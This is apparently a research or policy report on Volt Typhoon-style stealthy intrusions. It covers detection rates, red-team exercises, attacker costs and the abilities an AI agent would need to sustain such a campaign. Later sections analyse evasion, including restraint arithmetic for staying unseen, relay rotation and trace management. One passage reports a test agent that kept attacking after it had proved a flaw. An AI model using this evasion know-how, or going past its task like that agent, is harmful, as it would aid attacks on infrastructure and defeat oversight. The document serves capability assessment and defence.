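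Ferren and colleagues think American attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour so far. American operations against Chinese hackers have interrupted individual campaigns but done little to reduce the hackers' overall capacity. They want the US government to impose heavier penalties on China through more takedowns, sanctions and export controls, and to make networks harder to break into and quicker to recover.

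Cary doubts that the second part is realistic for the weakest victims. He told Lawfare that he could not imagine some of these organisations deterring China through better defences within the next decade, because they face a military with tens of thousands of people working on the problem. He also found it hard to say when in an escalating conflict China would decide to attack civilian infrastructure. An attack might delay American forces by a few days, but it might also persuade an undecided American public to fight, and Chinese planners presumably know that.

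## How well can defenders detect this kind of intrusion?

Defenders can find an intruder who lives off the land, but they need to know what is normal on their own network and have someone free to investigate anything unusual. Many organisations lack one or the other. In the best-documented exercise, the defenders' software detected several of the attackers' tools, but nobody followed up the alerts.

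### Logs, a baseline and a search for departures

Antivirus software has no malicious file to match when intruders use native tools, so defenders have to look at how people use those tools. CISA's *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), published the same day as the agencies' main advisory on Volt Typhoon, recommends collecting detailed logs from every system and copying them to a separate central store that an intruder can't alter. The organisation then uses the logs to establish a baseline of which tools each administrator uses, at what hours and from which machines. Software compares new activity with the baseline, and staff investigate the differences.

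CISA says there is rarely a single indicator of living off the land, so analysts usually have to combine several weak ones, and it warns that no solution is foolproof. For example, an administrator's account might log in to a file server at three in the morning from a laptop in the billing department. The server accepts the login because the password is correct. Only someone who knows that this administrator works days and always uses the same machine has a reason to look further.

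Small utilities often struggle with each part of this. Some suppliers charge extra for the detailed logs that reveal certain attacks. Evidence from network traffic is lost unless a sensor was already in place to capture it. Building a baseline requires security staff who understand how the IT team works, and CISA often finds the two teams working separately, even at larger organisations. A small utility may have no security staff and rely on an outside firm, as Littleton did.

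Looking for departures from normal activity also requires someone to adjust the alerts. Automated jobs, such as vulnerability scanners, constantly perform privileged actions that look suspicious. Unless someone configures the system to expect these actions, they trigger so many alerts that the others are hard to find.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when hostile commands are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large organisation logs 10 million commands a day and that ten of them are hostile. Its detector catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.01% of the harmless ones. Each day it then raises about 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the organisation needs about 21 full-time staff just to check them.

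| Commands a day | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.01% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

These figures are for a day when the intruder is active. An operator who visits four times a year would trigger 36 real alerts a year, and the large organisation's detector would raise 365,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 10,000 would be real.

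The last row could describe a small utility. On an ordinary day it would have ten false alarms, which one person could check in under two hours. It is therefore more likely to miss an intrusion because it lacks the logs, the detector or someone to check the alerts than because it gets too many alerts.

Analysts can improve their odds by grouping alerts by account. If the large organisation's 1,000 false alarms fall at random across 5,000 accounts, only about six accounts will have three or more in a day. An intruder who uses one account would cause nine alerts. An analyst who investigates only accounts with at least three alerts would have about seven to check, including the one the intruder is using.

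Real false alarms aren't random, though. Many come from the accounts that administrators and automated jobs use, and intruders want those same accounts. The rule also depends on the intruder doing everything in one day, which a patient operator doesn't need to do.

### What detection research has measured

*Survivalism* (Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, 2021) tested ten popular antivirus products against six known ways of using a Windows tool to launch a hostile program. The products caught four of the 60 combinations. The researchers told the manufacturers and retested nine months later, when the products caught 25. They then changed the hostile program but used the Windows tool in the same way, and got past the product in 19 of those 25 cases. Most of the improvement had come from recognising a particular program, not the misuse of the tool. Some manufacturers replied that stricter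 rules would cause too many false alarms.

Barr-Smith and colleagues also collected about 31.8 million malware samples and had reports on the behaviour of roughly half. On average, 9.4% of ordinary malware used built-in tools, compared with 26.3% of malware from state-linked and similar groups. About 2% of harmless programs also used them. But the study covered programs, which repeat the same steps on every machine, while Volt Typhoon's operators type commands and change their plans as they go.

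Defenders can also check which program started which, since a word processor, for example, should rarely start a scripting tool. *ProblemChild* (Filar and French, 2020) tested this approach on a simulated attack modelled on the Chinese group APT3. The system reduced about 50,000 events to 40 suspicious groups, each small enough for an analyst to read. But it completely missed the use of Remote Desktop, Volt Typhoon's usual way of moving between machines, because that doesn't depend on one program starting another in an unusual way. Filar and French also called the simulated activity "unrealistically loud", because nobody else was using the machines.

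*Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Tian and colleagues, 2021) used better data, from computers running Microsoft's EDR product. In active learning, the software chooses which examples a human expert should label next. This software chose the commands it classified with the least confidence and those that looked most unusual, and it needed only about 160 labelled commands to classify the rest well. With all 1,987 labelled commands, the best version had a false-alarm rate of about 2% and an F1 score of 96%, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

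About 77% of these commands were malicious, and all of them had already matched a suspicious pattern, so a 2% false-alarm rate measured on them can't be applied to 10 million routine commands. When an analyst checked new commands that the system had classified as malicious, 58% were malicious in the first round and 73% in the third, although these commands had been selected for their difficulty. The system had also learned to treat the names of two attack-simulation products as strong signs of malice. This worked because red teams had generated some of the data, but a spy is unlikely to leave such a clue.

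In the most directly relevant test, *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (September 2026) built a detector around BERT, a small language model from 2018. They added a component that reads individual characters, which makes disguised commands easier to recognise, and another that compares up to five commands within an hour. They trained and validated the detector on 7,049 commands, of which 436 were malicious.

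The main test matched 50 Volt Typhoon commands from Microsoft's and CISA's publications with 50 harmless commands that used the same tools. SENTINEL classified 92% of the commands correctly and caught 94% of the hostile ones. BERT alone caught only 58% of the hostile commands, though it had scored over 99% on the ordinary validation data. That data had about 15 harmless commands for every hostile one, so a detector that labeled everything harmless would have scored about 94%.

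SENTINEL performs less well when false alarms must be rare. On the validation data, it caught 81.8% of hostile commands at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the example above, that would mean about 10,000 false alarms a day for eight hostile commands caught. The 0.1% rate is also uncertain, because the validation set had only about 990 harmless commands and the rate is based on a single false alarm. Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the system at the scale of a large organisation, and that 24% of the malicious test commands resembled patterns in the training data.

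None of these tests closely resembles an intrusion by a patient human operator. SENTINEL's hostile commands came only from intrusions that investigators had caught, and its one-hour window is too short to connect a visit in March with another in June. An operator who logs in with a stolen password, opens Remote Desktop and reads some documents may leave hardly any commands to classify. The results show that machine learning can recognise many known hostile commands, but we can't use them to estimate the probability that a utility would notice Volt Typhoon. They also don't show what current language models, which are far more capable than BERT, could do with months of a network's logs.

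### SILENTSHIELD and other red-team exercises

In early 2023, a CISA red team attacked a large US federal agency without warning its defenders, in an exercise called SILENTSHIELD. The team got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, by tricking an employee into running a malicious program. It took over the agency's Windows network and crossed into partner organisations' networks. It then used a wider range of methods, often cruder ones, to attract attention. After five months the security staff still did not appear to be investigating, so the team told them about the intrusion.

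The agency's defenders had plenty of chances to notice the intrusion. Its EDR software had blocked several of the team's tools, including the one the employee ran, but the security staff didn't always read the alerts daily. A fault in another tool produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the monitoring systems didn't flag it as unusual. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on their own servers without the security staff knowing. The agency kept logs for only 60 to 90 days, so records of the first break-in could have expired before anyone looked for them.

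CISA describes the team as undetected, but the agency's software picked up more of the intrusion than the agency itself did. In some ways the team should also have been easier to catch than Volt Typhoon, because it used more than seven remote-control programs and left the system logs intact. The team and the agency then worked together for about three months. The agency became quicker at responding to known methods and found activity it had missed, though CISA published no figures for the improvement. SILENTSHIELD is only one case, and an agency with better routines might have stopped the team on the first day.

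CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another assessment in which a baseline proved useful. Over about three months, a red team attacked an American critical infrastructure organisation at its request. Defenders noticed someone using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusual durations, and discovered that the team had taken over a server that managed other systems. Over several weeks, they removed the team from all but four machines.

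As at Littleton, the defenders relied heavily on a warning from outside. CISA had already told the organisation about the flaw that let the red team in, and this prompted them to start looking. They did much less well on the Windows side of the network, where the red team took over a domain controller about two weeks after getting in. CISA says its red teams rarely meet defenders who can secure and monitor that part of a network quickly and effectively.

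### StealthCup

*StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that gave attackers better scores for avoiding detection. The 52 participants formed 12 teams, nine from companies and three from research groups. Each team started with control of one machine in its own copy of a small industrial company's network, which had 13 servers and a simulated controller for a water pump. The IT goal was to create a new administrator account, and the OT goal was to push the controller into an unsafe state that represented a chemical spill.

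Every alert added penalty points, with more for serious alerts, and the lowest total won. The organisers disabled any software that would have blocked an attack so they could measure detection alone. Teams saw their alerts almost immediately and could start again with a clean score, though each restart after the first increased their later penalties.

Eight teams achieved the IT goal. Only one reached the OT goal without being given credentials. That team ranked last for stealth in the IT contest because it had concentrated on finishing.

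The organisers ran four detection products in seven configurations. Of the 32 techniques they analysed, 11 set off no alert in any configuration. Before the contest, the organisers' customised versions of the two open-source products, Wazuh and Suricata, had detected every attack the organisers planned and carried out. Skilled people who could watch the alerts and try again were much better at evading detection than those rehearsed attacks. In one case, EDR caught a built-in Windows tool when a team ran it through one kind of remote-control program but missed the same command when it was run through another.

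The products also differed greatly in the share of their alerts that were false. In the three teams' runs that Kern and colleagues examined closely, that share was between 68% and 95% for Wazuh and zero for the commercial EDR, but the commercial products detected fewer attacks. The paper's summary gives a figure above 90% for both open-source products, while its detailed results show at most 14% for Suricata. The test network had no simulated employees doing ordinary work. A real network would have far more harmless activity that could trigger false alerts, so the EDR's zero is probably much too low.

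Kern and colleagues compared the contest with the 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon. They judged that 28 of the group's techniques were possible on the test network, and the teams had used all 28. The teams described 19 in their reports, and the organisers found the other nine in recorded traces.

The resemblance is weaker than it sounds. Many of the techniques, such as using a valid account or listing the services on a network, are common to most intruders. The contest didn't include breaking in through an internet-facing device or hiding behind hijacked routers, which are typical of Volt Typhoon. Its rules also forbade tampering with logs, which the group sometimes does. All the recorded results came within about six and a half hours of one another, so nobody had to keep access for months.

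The contest also couldn't test the baseline approach central to the joint guidance, because there was no normal behaviour to learn. Two companies that sell this kind of detection, Darktrace and ExtraHop, declined to take part because their products need roughly 500 devices to establish a useful baseline. A vendor may have other reasons for avoiding a public test, but if the number is right, small utilities with far fewer devices would have to rely on someone who knows the network personally. That is feasible where three people look after forty machines and one of them has time to do it.

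In real intrusions, the share of techniques that go undetected could be lower or higher than the contest's 11 out of 32. It could be lower because a real operator usually can't see the defenders' alerts or start again, which would make hiding harder. But the contest counted a technique as detected if it set off any alert, and SILENTSHIELD showed that alerts don't help if nobody reads them, so the real share could also be higher.

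### Defences that don't depend on recognising commands

Some defences work without anyone deciding whether a command is hostile. Phishing-resistant login requires a physical key or similar proof that works only with the genuine service, so a password cracked from a stolen account database is no longer enough. This would weaken Volt Typhoon's main way of keeping access. But automated accounts often have broad permissions and no second login check. The SILENTSHIELD team bypassed the login by waiting for an administrator to log in and then taking over the session. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a VPN gateway may not have to log in either.

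Segmentation seems to have protected the most important equipment in the infrastructure assessment. CISA (2024) announced that the red team had compromised a dashboard for the operational technology (OT), but the full advisory adds that the team never found a way into the internal network that held the OT devices.

Segmentation also helps with detection. On a well-divided network, few people have a reason to try to cross a boundary, so a blocked attempt is worth investigating. CISA also recommends restricting administrators to dedicated machines and a short list of tools, which makes any other use stand out. If these measures cut the commands that need checking from 10 million a day to 10,000, and the intruder's ten were among them, the detector in the earlier example would raise one false alarm alongside nine real ones. The detector would need a false-alarm rate a thousand times lower to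 do as well on all 10 million commands, and that improvement is much less likely than an organisation making these changes to its network.

Decoys use the same principle. StealthCup's organisers planted files that nobody had a legitimate reason to open, and these exposed some teams in early runs, though the teams seem to have avoided them after restarting. A real intruder doesn't get to see the alert and try again, so decoys probably work better outside a contest.

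Replacing old equipment removes known flaws and may let an organisation stop making security exceptions for it. The infrastructure organisation had weakened the protection on a shared file store to suit several old systems. This let the red team read the personal folders of hundreds of users, where it found 61 private login keys and a working password. New equipment doesn't prevent zero-day attacks, and it accumulates known flaws if nobody updates it.

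Small utilities have little money for these measures. For a utility without security staff, a login key is probably a better first purchase than a detection product, because the key keeps working when nobody is reading the alerts.

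## Where does the effort go in such a campaign?

Nobody has published evidence of how Volt Typhoon's staff spend their time. Investigators can date a login or count scans, but they can't see the weeks someone may have spent reading about a substation beforehand. The best evidence on effort comes from other Chinese hacking operations, whose prices and tools have become public, and from a survey in which Google's specialists estimated what it would take to repeat famous attacks.

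### What hacking contractors charge

In February 2024 someone published internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the state. In Krebs on Security (2024), Dakota Cary of SentinelOne said the files showed that government demand was driving a "competitive marketplace" of contractors. Al Majalla's *I-Soon leak reveals inner workings of China cyber attacks* reports that the company received up to $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. i-Soon's employees complained about low pay, according to IT Brew (2024).

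In March 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleged in *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* that i-Soon charged China's intelligence and police ministries about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. According to the office, i-Soon worked for at least 43 of the ministries' bureaus from about 2016 to 2023, earned tens of millions of dollars and at times had over 100 employees. The defendants are still at large, so no court has tested these claims, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2025) called them a "smear".

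If i-Soon earned $40 million over eight years with 100 staff, it took in $50,000 per employee per year. At that rate, the price of one inbox would pay for roughly 2.5 to 18 months of one person's work. The price also had to cover failed attempts, tools and profit, so a successful break-in probably took much less work than that.

i-Soon's prices are a poor guide to the cost of pre-positioning, because its customers were paying for stolen data. The company sometimes hacked a target on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. A contractor paid for each stolen inbox earns nothing by keeping hidden access to a water utility for four years. A state that wants such access therefore has to pay people to wait, and no public price list seems to cover that service.

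i-Soon also had separate teams for breaking in and for research, a sales director, and its own software for phishing and password cracking. This fits the argument of the political scientist Max Smeets in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that a state cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He considers people the most important, and includes the lawyers, linguists and administrators as well as the hackers.

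### Software scans, and people follow up

*Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (advisory AA26-281A), which the FBI issued with other American and allied agencies on 8 October 2026, describes how one operation combines software with manual work. The operation involves Integrity Technology Group, the company behind the Raptor Train botnet, and the hackers it equips. These hackers are not Volt Typhoon and mainly steal data, but they also live off the land.

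The hackers automate much of their search for targets. The Hacker News' *FBI Says China-Linked Hackers Ran Portal Giving Third Parties Access* (2026) reports that they have used MicroScan, a scanner with more than 1,300 scripts, since as early as 2017. The Justice Department (2026) says a botnet helped with the scanning. Starks' *DOJ, FBI seize Flax Typhoon-linked hacking tools Microscan, FishHub* (2026) reports that the targets included a power company in South Carolina.

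The later steps also use software, but they seem to need more human judgement. *UK Allies Warn of Cyber Threat from China's Integrity Technology Group* (Muncaster, 2026) lists tools including programs for guessing passwords and copying mailboxes, but someone has to choose the accounts and decide what to do with a working password. The agencies describe this mix of software and human work but don't measure how much each contributes. They also use one label for the company and the hackers it enables, which makes it hard to tell who did what.

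The scale of automated scanning is clearer for QTFY, the supplier whose systems the FBI shut down in August 2026. In an affidavit quoted in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026), an FBI agent said QTFY's scanner processed over two million tasks on one day in 2024, or about 23 per second. At one minute per task, the same work would take more than 4,000 people an eight-hour day. Ordinary software already does this scanning with little human effort, so an AI system would probably help more by judging which results are worth pursuing.

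### What an exploit costs

Breaking in can take little effort if the attacker doesn't mind who the victim is. The eight flaws in AA26-281A's summary were all publicly known, and their catalogue numbers date from 2014 to 2023. The agencies think the hackers' use of free scanners suggests they tend to look for more vulnerable targets. A group that needs access to a particular port in Guam has less choice and may have to find or buy a new flaw.

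The best-known prices for zero-days are for phones. In 2024 Crowdfense, a company that buys exploits, offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. Flaws in routers and management platforms probably cost much less, but that is a guess. A state that finds its own flaws uses its researchers' time instead of buying exploits.

An attacker can also spread the cost of an exploit over many victims. According to Kapko, QTFY used several zero-days in Ivanti products in September 2024 to enter three national laboratories, two health agencies and a manufacturer of security devices. A $1 million exploit would cost about $167,000 per victim if it opened six networks, and $5,000 if it opened 200.

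Some groups buy access to victims' networks. *China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure* (gHale, 2026) reports that QTFY's members traded exploits and network access through freelance brokers. In such cases, anyone looking only at the buyer's staff would underestimate the effort behind an intrusion.

### How Google DeepMind looks for expensive phases

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) offer a more systematic way to estimate effort in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main danger from advanced AI in hacking is a sharp drop in the effort attacks require. Some attacks are rare because few people have the time or skill for the hardest stages, and cheap AI could remove that barrier.

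They first studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks, together with other incident records, and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then identify the phases that are most demanding for the attacker and test AI systems on tasks from those phases. The tests should measure the time saved, the success rate, the skill a user still needs and how easily the work extends to more targets. They use the results to score how much the AI system would reduce the resources needed for whole attacks.

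Ten offensive security experts from Google checked the bottlenecks by estimating what a Google specialist of median skill would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The attacks included the 2015 power cut in Ukraine but not Volt Typhoon. Rodriguez and colleagues valued the labour using a salary of $500,000 and defined a bottleneck as any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's resources.

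| Phase | Average share of resources | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing malware and exploits) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (what the attacker came to do) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation (setting up a lasting foothold) | 3.2% | 2 |

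If AI cut the cost of weaponization by 90% and changed nothing else, the average attack would cost about 32% less. The same cut for installation would save less than 3%, so on these figures persistence looks hardly worth testing.

Of the 13 attacks, the SolarWinds operation, discovered in 2020, is the most like a long, quiet stay, and its costs were distributed very differently from the average. Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in widely used network software and then spied on selected customers for months. Rodriguez and colleagues treat the operation as an outlier, and without it the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11%. The shares in the table add up to about 100%, which suggests that they are averages over all 13 attacks. If so, actions on objectives took about 97% of the resources in SolarWinds, or roughly $6.6 million, which would pay for about 13 years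 of one expert's work at the survey's salary.

The survey's salary figure also affects how much of the budget goes to exploits. Suppose an operation takes ten person-years of labour and one exploit that costs $500,000. The exploit is 9% of the total cost if each person-year costs $500,000, but half if it costs the $50,000 estimated for i-Soon. Lower salaries also make waiting cheaper.

Rodriguez and colleagues think evaluators neglect evasion and persistence. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a long-superseded model, on 50 challenges, allowing it 30 commands for each. It solved 40% of the operational security challenges but only 6.25% of those about exploiting flaws. They suggest that the operational security tasks needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. The percentages fit six successes in 15 challenges and one in 16, which are small samples. Thirty commands are also too few to show whether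 a system can keep access for months.

### A rough profile for a long, quiet operation

The table below applies this evidence to a campaign like Volt Typhoon's. "Measured" means someone has counted or timed part of the work, but not the staff hours behind it.

| Work | Evidence about effort | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanning is almost free at the margin | Measured for QTFY |
| | Studying one organisation and its staff takes skilled time | Unknown amount |
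| Relay infrastructure | Operators can rebuild a chain in minutes | Measured |
| | Keeping devices ready for use takes continuous preparation | Inferred |
| Exploits | Expensive for well-defended products, but shared among victims | Inferred |
| Credential work | Took 90 minutes in one case, and operators repeat it over the years | Measured once; total unknown |
| Upkeep | Few hours at each victim, spread over years | Inferred |
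| OT knowledge | Perhaps two months to develop part of one Russian attack | Inferred |
| Restraint | Little active work, but staff must remain available | Unknown |

Maintaining access probably takes fewer people than the campaign's length suggests. The FBI knew of about 200 victims in late 2023, and Silent Train sessions lasted about four hours on average. If operators visited each victim four times a year (an invented rate), they would spend 3,200 hours a year connected, which is less than two full-time jobs. Even if each of those hours required nine more hours of preparation and analysis, a team of about 18 could do the work.

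What attackers learn about one victim's OT is harder to reuse against another. Two water companies may have the same Windows server but different pumps, wiring and emergency procedures. A plan to disrupt both on the same day might need two separate studies, and engineers as well as hackers. If the group only wants to cause disorder wherever it can, it could skip much of this work. The effort spent on OT therefore depends heavily on the group's aim, which outsiders don't know.

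### Why doing less can be worth as much as skill

Restraint takes little active work, so an estimate based on effort gives it almost no weight. Its value is that it improves the intruders' chance of staying hidden. If defenders notice each action independently with probability p, the chance that they notice none of n actions is (1 − p)^n.

| Chance of detection per action | Number of actions | Chance that all go unseen |
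|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 82% |
| 1% | 20 | 82% |

When p is small, the chance of remaining unseen depends almost entirely on the expected number of detections, which is p multiplied by n. An operator therefore gains about as much from taking a tenth as many actions as from making each action a tenth as likely to be detected. To have a 90% chance of remaining unseen, the operator could take only ten actions if each had a 1% chance of detection, or 105 if each had a 0.1% chance.

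The actions aren't really independent, partly because networks differ. Suppose half of all utilities never notice anything, while the other half notice each action 2% of the time. The average chance of detection per action is still 1%, but the chance that all 200 actions at a randomly chosen utility go unnoticed rises from 13% to 51%. Restraint makes no difference at the utilities that never notice anything, but at the others, cutting 200 actions to 20 raises the chance of staying hidden from about 2% to 67%. The operator may not know which kind of network they are in.

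Repeating an action may also add less risk than the formula implies, because a detector that missed it once will probably miss it again. But one alert can make all later actions riskier. Defenders can also find old actions by searching their logs after a public advisory, when it is too late for the operator to avoid taking them. Discovery at one victim can also expose relays that the operator uses against others.

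Restraint and skill also affect each other. Exploring a network risks detection, but it teaches the operator what is normal there. If an operator skipped the exploration and took only 20 actions, each with a 5% chance of detection, the chance that all of them would go unseen would be just 36%. The best strategy is therefore to explore only until later actions are safe, though no published data show when that is.

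### How the weights would change

An assessor concerned with speed would give most weight to exploits and to stealing an administrator's password quickly, while one who counts victims would emphasise scanning and exploits that work on many networks. An assessor concerned with a long, quiet stay should give more weight to relays, fresh credentials, knowledge of the particular network and, if the aim is physical disruption, operational technology (OT). Restraint is better measured by its effect on the intrusion's survival than by its share of the effort, which is a poor guide to its value.

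The right weights for the phases of an intrusion are very uncertain, and the choice can change which AI system looks more dangerous. Suppose one system scores 80 out of 100 on getting in and 30 on everything afterwards, while another scores 40 and 60. The first has the higher weighted average if getting in has more than about 43% of the weight. In the DeepMind survey, the four phases up to and including exploitation took about 73% of the resources on average, but in SolarWinds they apparently took no more than 3%.

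The right weight is probably below 43% for a utility that Volt Typhoon has had access to for five years, but it could well be higher for the campaign as a whole, since the group has used several zero-days and keeps breaking into new networks. An assessor would do better to publish the separate scores and the results under several sets of weights than to defend one set.

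## Which abilities would an AI system need to do this?

An AI system would need about ten abilities to copy a campaign like Volt Typhoon's from start to finish, in addition to the ordinary skills of stealing credentials and moving between machines. Operators could buy or borrow some of the ten, and a few hardly matter unless the intruder plans to stay for months.

The table lists sub-capabilities drawn from the documented cases. It includes an ability if investigators recorded behaviour that seems to depend on it, and if lacking it could make an intrusion fail even when everything else went well. The last column matters because an AI system doesn't have to do anything that a person or an ordinary program can do for it.

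| Sub-capability | Definition | Observed behaviour | What success would look like | Could a person or ordinary software supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning an organisation from outside | Finding out who runs the network, how it is laid out and how it is protected | Operators studied staff, systems and security measures before breaking in | An accurate profile that marks guesses as guesses | Yes, a person with search tools |
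| Running and retiring relays | Assembling a route through other people's devices and giving it up in time | Operators rebuilt chains in minutes and cleaned up after use | The target sees only plausible addresses, and no two operations share a device | Yes, a supplier such as QTFY |
| Entry through edge devices | Getting into a chosen organisation through its router, firewall or gateway | Operators used both known flaws and zero-days | Access to the named target, not just to any target | Yes, a partner such as SYLVANITE |
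| Fitting in with one network | Working out what is normal there and acting within it | Operators saved login records and may have avoided odd hours | The network's own administrators can't pick out the agent's sessions | Partly; software can summarise logs, but someone must interpret them |
| Estimating visibility | Predicting what record or alert an action will cause before taking it | Operators preferred built-in tools | Predictions match the records and alerts that follow | Partly; an expert can review planned actions |
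| Managing traces and attribution | Limiting the evidence left behind and any links to other operations | Operators cleared some logs and disguised files | Investigators with full logs can't connect the intrusion to its operator or to other victims | Partly; software can do routine clean-up |
| Keeping access through change | Noticing that a way in is closing and replacing it | Operators copied account databases repeatedly over years | Access survives password changes, departures and new equipment | Partly; a person can do it, but for fewer victims |
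| Holding a plan and accurate notes | Recording what is known, and since when, so that work can resume after a long gap | Operators returned to one administrator's data after four months | The agent resumes without repeating work or trusting stale facts | Largely; a database stores notes, and a person can check them |
| OT knowledge | Understanding what a physical process does and what would disrupt it | Operators took diagrams of relays and switchgear | An engineer from the site agrees with the agent's account | Yes, an engineer |
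| Choosing to do nothing | Stopping when more activity would add more risk than value | Operators did little after obtaining working accounts | The agent stops once it has enough and stays idle although it could act | Crudely; a timer or a human supervisor can limit activity |

The evidence is better for some rows than others. Investigators could establish that operators had copied an account database more than once. Nobody observed an operator judging how visible a command would be, so the evidence for that row is the operators' choice of tools. Restraint is harder still to confirm. CISA takes the lack of activity after a credential theft as a sign that the operators want to keep their access. That is reasonable, but an operator busy with other victims would leave the same gap in the logs.

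### What the abilities involve

Studying an organisation from outside is probably the easiest of the ten abilities for a language model, since most of the material is public text. The difficulty is knowing what the public pages leave out. An agent that reports three administrators when there are five does less harm to the plan if it marks the number as a guess.

Running relays takes logistics more than insight. Black Lotus Labs found that Volt Typhoon keeps its operations separate, presumably so that the loss of one reveals little about the rest. AI agents may already be able to do a rough version of this. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) cites a preliminary account of a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents kept moving their control channel across public services and short-lived computing environments. Nobody has measured how easily defenders would detect that.

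For entry, an assessor should count only break-ins at the organisation that the operator named.

Estimating visibility means predicting what record an action will leave, whether the record will raise an alert and whether anyone will read the alert. An assessor can score these predictions. If an agent gives each of 100 actions a 5% chance of raising an alert, about five should raise one. Human operators aren't perfect at this either. Microsoft saw Volt Typhoon adjust and repeat some commands, and each repeat could leave another record.

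To manage its traces, an intruder has to know which ones survive. At one victim, the operators created a file in a shared folder, apparently containing system information, and later deleted it, but investigators could still see from the file system's index that it had existed. Even if an intruder removes every trace from a server, investigators may still identify it if it uses the same relay against another victim.

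The ability to keep access as a network changes becomes important only in long intrusions. As an invented example, suppose a company makes staff change their passwords every 90 days, and an intruder steals one at a random point in the cycle. The stolen password has about an 84% chance of still working two weeks later. Over five years, the user will change it about 20 times. An agent that can steal a password but can't tell when that password is about to expire would do well in a two-week test and could be locked out within three months.

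Notes go stale in much the same way. If 2% of the facts in an agent's notes become false each month, about 78% are still true after a year. But if a plan relies on five of those facts, the chance that all five are still true is only about 30%. The agent can recheck them first, but this creates more activity in the network.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described AI agents as reliably failing on longer tasks and losing track of their progress. It also estimated that the length of task they could handle was doubling about every seven months, a rate that would make it about 2.7 times as long by December. An intruder can stay in a network for five years without working continuously. If an operator visits for four hours every three months, an agent doing the same job has to manage four hours at a time and leave notes good enough for the next visit. A newer model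 may well be able to do that.

An AI system's knowledge of operational technology (OT) is easy to overrate, because the system can explain fluently how substations work and still be wrong about the target substation. Dragos reported that the intruders at Littleton were interested in OT data, which suggests that they needed local detail as well as general engineering knowledge.

*StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) provides a good example of an agent lacking restraint. The test gave AI agents small web applications to attack, and a panel of three language models judged how discreetly the agents worked. In one task, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the flaw with a harmless request and received the code that marked success. It then kept testing and sent a request to change an existing project. Dawson and Wood attribute this to the agent having no rule for stopping once it had enough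 proof. A timer could keep such an agent switched off between visits, but the agent would still need to recognize during a session that it had already achieved its goal.

### Operational security and environment-specific tradecraft

Operational security is everything an operator does to avoid being noticed, traced or identified. Environment-specific tradecraft means matching one's actions to what is normal in a particular network. The two overlap because an intruder who fits in attracts less notice. But operational security habits such as using a clean relay and leaving no files are useful against any victim, while tradecraft relies on local knowledge that does not carry over to the next one, such as who works on Sundays at a particular water company.

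Suppose an AI agent has an administrator's password at a small water company. It connects through a fresh relay in the right city, brings in no files and leaves nothing that links the intrusion to any other victim. On a Sunday it opens a Remote Desktop session to the billing server. The company's three administrators never use Remote Desktop for that server, because the server is in the next room. One of them reads the log on Monday and knows at once that something is wrong, though nobody can work out who did it.

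Agent B finds in the login records that one administrator checks the same server at seven each morning from the same laptop, so it works at that time and from that laptop. Nobody at the company notices. But Agent B connects through a rented server that it has also used against five other companies. When one of those companies finds the server's address and reports it, investigators discover all six intrusions.

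Agent A has good operational security but poor environment-specific tradecraft, and Agent B has the reverse. A single mark for stealth would hide this difference, and the two agents need different defences. The water company could catch Agent A without outside help if someone reads the logs, but catching Agent B depends on companies sharing what they find.

Volt Typhoon's operators show some of both. In one compromise, they tried to scan the network with a program that the victim's administrators already kept there. The same program might have stood out at a company that didn't use it.

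AI could be unusually good at imitating normal behaviour on a network, since a language model can read months of login records far faster than a person can. It still has to obtain the records, and someone might notice it doing so. StealthCup, the contest Kern and colleagues ran, provides little evidence about this ability because its network had hardly any normal behaviour to imitate.

### Ability and disposition

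A model that can act stealthily may not do so. An assessor therefore needs to know whether the model can act stealthily, whether it does when told to, and whether it does without being told. Tests often measure only one of these.

Dawson and Wood gave their agents a neutral prompt that said nothing about stealth, so they measured what the agents did on their own. In the experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the instructions told the agent to be patient and stealthy like a state hacking group, to keep a detailed log and to stop work at any sign of detection. Those results show what an agent does when given such instructions. Neither approach finds the limit of a model's ability. Finding it might take special training, better tools and many attempts, all of which a state could afford.

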